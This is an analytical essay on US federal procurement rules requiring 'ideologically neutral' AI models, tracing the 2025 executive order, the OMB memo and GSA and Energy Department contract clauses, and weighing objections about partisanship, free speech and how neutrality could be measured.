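Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

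Under the second principle, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A speech in favour of a fuel tax is therefore allowed if a student asks for it. A supplier could apparently also sell a model it had trained to favour low taxes if it disclosed the fact, since the order lets suppliers comply by publishing a system prompt, specifications or test results. The order does not define "end user". If only a department's buyers could read the supplier's documents, a driver using the department's chatbot would get slanted answers without seeing the disclosure.

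The word "intentionally" also means that a leaning a model picked up from its training data, without anyone choosing it, does not obviously breach that sentence.

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the results of paired-prompt tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The memo suggests that public-facing models, of which official chatbots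 are the clearest example, may need this extra documentation.

A supplier that refuses to correct a breach can lose its contract and, under the order, has to pay for removing its model. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thinks these controls are too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers test their own models and also receive users' complaints, which they have an obvious interest in dismissing. The second objection is slightly overstated, because the memo also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report bad answers, but that process doesn't cover citizens who use an official chatbot.

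Hickok's strongest point concerns contracts that predate the memo, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable" or before extending them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok until about March 2027. Unless that contract was amended, Grok could remain exempt from the memo's terms for about 15 of the 24 months the memo is due to last. Hickok's group and others had already complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In March 2026, she reported that the administration was still expanding the use of Grok.

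### From a principle to a contract term

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter of 8 May 2026 to its contracting officers, includes a ready-made clause for applying the principles to new contracts in which AI is a predominant function. For now, the letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

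The clause defines neutrality by what a model does. When the user has not asked for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not consistently help or harm any party, ideology or "viewpoint". This definition also covers a leaning that nobody chose, unlike the order's sentence about developers, which concerns what they intended.

Suppose a department's staff repeatedly get answers from a supplier's model saying that fuel taxes are unfair. The supplier should have tested for this, because the clause requires documented bias tests, with paired prompts where feasible, and a new check every year. If the department finds the fault first, it can send a notice of non-compliance and set a period for the supplier to fix the fault at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or terminate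 the contract.

Read literally, though, the clause requires too much. A truthful answer about air pollution, for example, puts the viewpoint that exhaust fumes are harmless at a disadvantage. The clause also requires truth-seeking but does not rank the two principles. A sensible contracting officer would apply neutrality to questions of value and truth-seeking to questions of fact, but if an officer did not, the supplier would have little in the text to rely on.

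The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to write a clause for the many contracts it manages, some of which other agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It restored the reference to DEI, omitted the exception for prompted or disclosed judgments, and let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to show the supplier.

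GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) asked for comments by 3 August. The new draft no longer mentioned DEI. It would bar contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through the choice of training data, retrieval sources, system prompts or other settings, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

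GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported for the trade publication FedScoop that much of the industry's criticism was about who would be responsible for neutrality. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider accountable for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia raised the case of a developer that publishes an open model for anyone to download. Such a developer may have no dealings with the government, so it could not fulfil the duties that a contractor would have to pass down to it. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. A coalition of contractors wrote that companies in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", and BSA, a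 software industry group, called the neutrality requirements infeasible.

These companies want government business on easy terms, but Palantir and Nvidia identified a real difficulty. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a department chooses the documents it uses. If the chatbot then calls the fuel tax unfair, a clause that holds the contractor responsible for everything may penalize a company that could not have prevented the statement.

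GSA conceded much of this. In the autumn it issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to the unbiased AI principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the supplier's share of the removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value.

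The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, said that GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of government-wide contracts in November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

| Text | Rule on neutrality | Names DEI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments, unless prompted or disclosed | Yes |
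| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments, with no exception | Yes |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers must not favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint | No |
| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | No intentional judgments, including through training data, retrieval or system prompts | No |
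| GSA's clause, October 2026 | No direct ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | No |

The order and the memo still bind agencies, so neutrality remains a condition of federal purchases even though GSA's clause now barely mentions it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who welcomed the change and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

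### The developers' own rules

Anthropic, whose Claude model writes GOV.UK Chat's answers, publishes a constitution that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version's passage on even-handedness compares Claude to a judge, a mediator and a civil servant, because people in these roles serve others across deep political and moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should be able to make a strong case for views it does not hold. To avoid false balance, it should also state clear evidence plainly, even when some people will dislike it.

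Claude resembles a civil servant in its reticence but not in the rest of the job. A civil servant works for whichever party is in government, whereas a judge hears both sides and a mediator helps both. Claude will also, by default, argue against government policy on request, which officials may not do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, makes an objective point of view their default. On a subject with several perspectives, a model should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. It must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. These rules largely overlap with the American order, but they don't name any particular agenda.

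Both companies treat balance as a default that an operator, the organisation building on the model, can change. This lets a company build a debating coach that argues one side. It also means that the developer's rule may not keep a government chatbot balanced when a minister presses for it to take a side. How far the chatbot can depart from balance depends on the instruction.

Anthropic's rules allow officials to have Claude give the government's published reasons for the fuel tax and attribute them. The answer is one-sided but honest, which is what the Civil Service Code calls for. If officials tell Claude to argue that the tax is fair, it might well comply, since operators can ask for persuasive writing, but the officials would be breaching the Code. If they tell it to say that vans are exempt when they are not, Claude should refuse, because the constitution does not let operators use it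 to deceive users in ways that harm them. Anthropic's rule on honesty therefore protects the public from their own government more than its rule on even-handedness does.

In American contracts, GSA's clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the Wiley alert. The March draft went further, barring models from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But that draft also said that it did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model trained to refuse could therefore keep refusing, and the government would be left with a legal claim.

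The government can also stop buying from a supplier. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) says the March draft required suppliers to let the government use their models for any "lawful Government purpose", a condition Anthropic had resisted in its dispute with the defence department. After that dispute, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Any supplier deciding whether its model should refuse a partisan instruction would take this into account, even though the dispute was not about political neutrality.

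### May the state insist on neutral models?

The case for the American approach is a short argument:

1. The state may choose the tools it buys.
2. Neutrality can be specified well enough to put in a contract.
3. So the state may require the models it buys to be neutral.

The first premise, that a government may set conditions on what it buys, is hard to dispute in general. A department may require electric vans or software that works with a screen reader, and few people would think this unfair to the makers of diesel vans. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market, and asserts only the government's right to be selective about the models it buys.

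However, if the state may buy whatever tools it likes, it may also buy a model that flatters the president. Another principle has to rule that out, such as the duty not to spend public money on party purposes. The right to choose tools allows a government to ask for neutrality, but it doesn't explain why a government should do so or guarantee that what it asks for is neutral.

The second premise is weaker. Both sides should be able to tell whether a supplier has met a contract term, and they can't with "unsolicited ideological content", as Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to Will. She supports testing models for bias but fears that the government could use the phrase to mean "we've decided that 'X' content is 'ideological'" and refuse to work with a supplier on that basis.

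A numerical standard would be clearer, but it has to allow for chance. Suppose a contract says that a model fails if its refusal rates on left-wing and right-wing requests differ by more than three percentage points, and a tester puts 400 requests from each side to a model that refuses 10% of both in the long run. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 2.1 points, so the model would fail roughly one test in six despite treating both sides equally. With 4,000 requests from each side, it would almost never fail. A supplier that lost a contract on the smaller test could fairly complain, but if the government kept its benchmark secret, the supplier could not find out how many requests the test used.

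A number also does not determine which requests belong in the test or what counts as an unbiased answer. Published measurements of models' leanings differ on the same choice of baseline. The second premise is probably true of narrow rules, such as refusing both sides equally often or attributing the government's judgments to the government, but it is doubtful for neutrality in general.

### The objection that the order takes a side

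The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies built into AI models. It lists incorporating concepts like critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's faults. At the signing, Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported. Critics can reasonably question whether a rule that labels one side's ideas as dogma can require neutrality.

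The order could affect what a chatbot reports as well as its tone. If someone asks a federal chatbot whether employers discriminate against applicants with distinctively Black names, truth-seeking requires it to report that large field experiments have found such applicants get somewhat fewer replies. But a supplier might worry that this finding sounds like one of the concepts listed in the order, and train its model to be vague.

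Defenders of the order have some good replies. The rule gives DEI as one example, so a model that pushed a right-wing dogma would breach it too. The order also cites failures that people of any party should recognise, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers. The administration has since removed the phrase from the memo that agencies apply.

The last reply is the most persuasive, but anyone who makes it also concedes the point. The successor test shows why, since a Democratic president could keep the memo's definition word for word but would surely delete the order's. An order banning "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism" would raise the same problem from the other side. Its text would still forbid left-wing dogmas, but few Republicans would believe that officials meant to enforce it evenly.

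No wording can guarantee that the principles will be enforced evenly. The complaint about Grok gave the administration a chance to show that it would apply them to a supplier accused of leaning right, but by Hickok's account it had taken no action by March 2026. America.gov, which runs partly on Grok, is a different sort of test because truth-seeking there meant contradicting the president. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks GSA's final clause still leaves an official "a little bit of room" to coerce a supplier, though less than the drafts did, because it has less text to abuse.

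### The free-speech objection

A second objection is that the state is using its money to control what companies say. The best reply is to distinguish the government's speech from everyone else's. If a chatbot's answers are the department's publications, the department may specify what they contain, just as it may specify the text of a leaflet without restricting the free speech of the printer it hires.

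American courts limit what the government may demand of those it pays. In 1996, in a case brought by a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's commissioners, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for what they say. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could not make the groups profess its beliefs as their own, although it could decide what its money paid for.

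By analogy, a department could require neutral answers on its own chatbot but could not cancel a contract because the supplier's chief executive had attacked the president. Cases between these two are harder, such as an objection to how a model was trained. The order covers how a model was "developed", and a developer normally trains one model for all its customers. If a federal buyer objected to something in the training, the company would have to build a second model or change the one it sells to everybody, and the condition would then affect much more than the government's chatbot.

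Defenders can answer that suppliers may comply through disclosure or a separate configuration, and that the order directs OMB to "avoid over-prescription". This is a reasonable defence of the order as written, but it would have been a weaker defence of GSA's June draft, which expressly covered the selection of training data. Courts have not settled whether choices about training are a company's speech at all, so the objection is better seen as a reason to regulate answers on the government's service than as proof that the order is unlawful.

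### Conduct and built-in views

The civil service long ago chose to regulate officials' conduct, the equivalent of regulating an AI system's answers. The Code sets no test of belief, so a press officer of the extreme right could work loyally for Tony Benn. Britain's 2010 Act requires departments to select staff on merit after fair and open competition. A department that asked applicants about systemic racism and rejected those who believed it exists would be accused of choosing staff for their politics.

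Part of the reason for this is respect for officials' freedom of conscience, which does not protect a model. A buyer does not wrong Claude or Grok by examining its built-in views and choosing something else. Buyers may even have reason to be stricter with models than with people. An official who dislikes the fuel tax knows it and can try to be fair, while a model's leaning may show only in which facts it puts first. A manager can also judge the official from a sample of letters, but a model writes far more answers than anyone can read, in conversations that nobody planned.

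These are good reasons to test a model before buying it, especially on subjects where it leans. They are weaker reasons to make its views a condition of purchase, because the public sees only its answers, which may not reflect those views. A model with a measurable leaning might still explain the fuel tax impeccably from GOV.UK's pages, and a partisan line in the system prompt might be repeated even by a model with a perfect score for balance.

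The American rules also place nearly all the duties on the supplier. They protect the government from a company's politics, whereas civil service impartiality protects citizens and future governments from the politics of those in office. If GSA's staff wrote a partisan system prompt for America.gov, Google and xAI would not have broken any promise. An agency might even argue that it was the "end user" and had prompted the judgment, so the order's exception covered the prompt. A citizen could not challenge this under the order, because its closing provisions give nobody a right to enforce it in court.

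A contract modelled on the civil service would divide the duties differently. The supplier would promise that its model follows an instruction to attribute judgments to the government in, say, 98% of answers to an agreed set of questions. Both sides could read the questions and rerun them after every update. The supplier would promise nothing about the model's views. The department would promise not to insert party-political instructions and to keep a dated record of every change to the prompt. This would also meet Palantir's complaint, since each party would be responsible only for what it controls.

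Such a contract could let the supplier's model refuse, without penalty, an instruction to state a falsehood or attack a party. Human officials have always been able to refuse improper orders, at some risk to themselves, and GSA's March draft would have removed a model's closest equivalent to that ability. But a private company would then be deciding what counts as improper. Letting the model refuse only instructions to make false statements of fact or openly attack parties would keep that power small. The contract could also require the supplier to report each refusal to an inspector independent of both the company and the department, who could check how the power was used.
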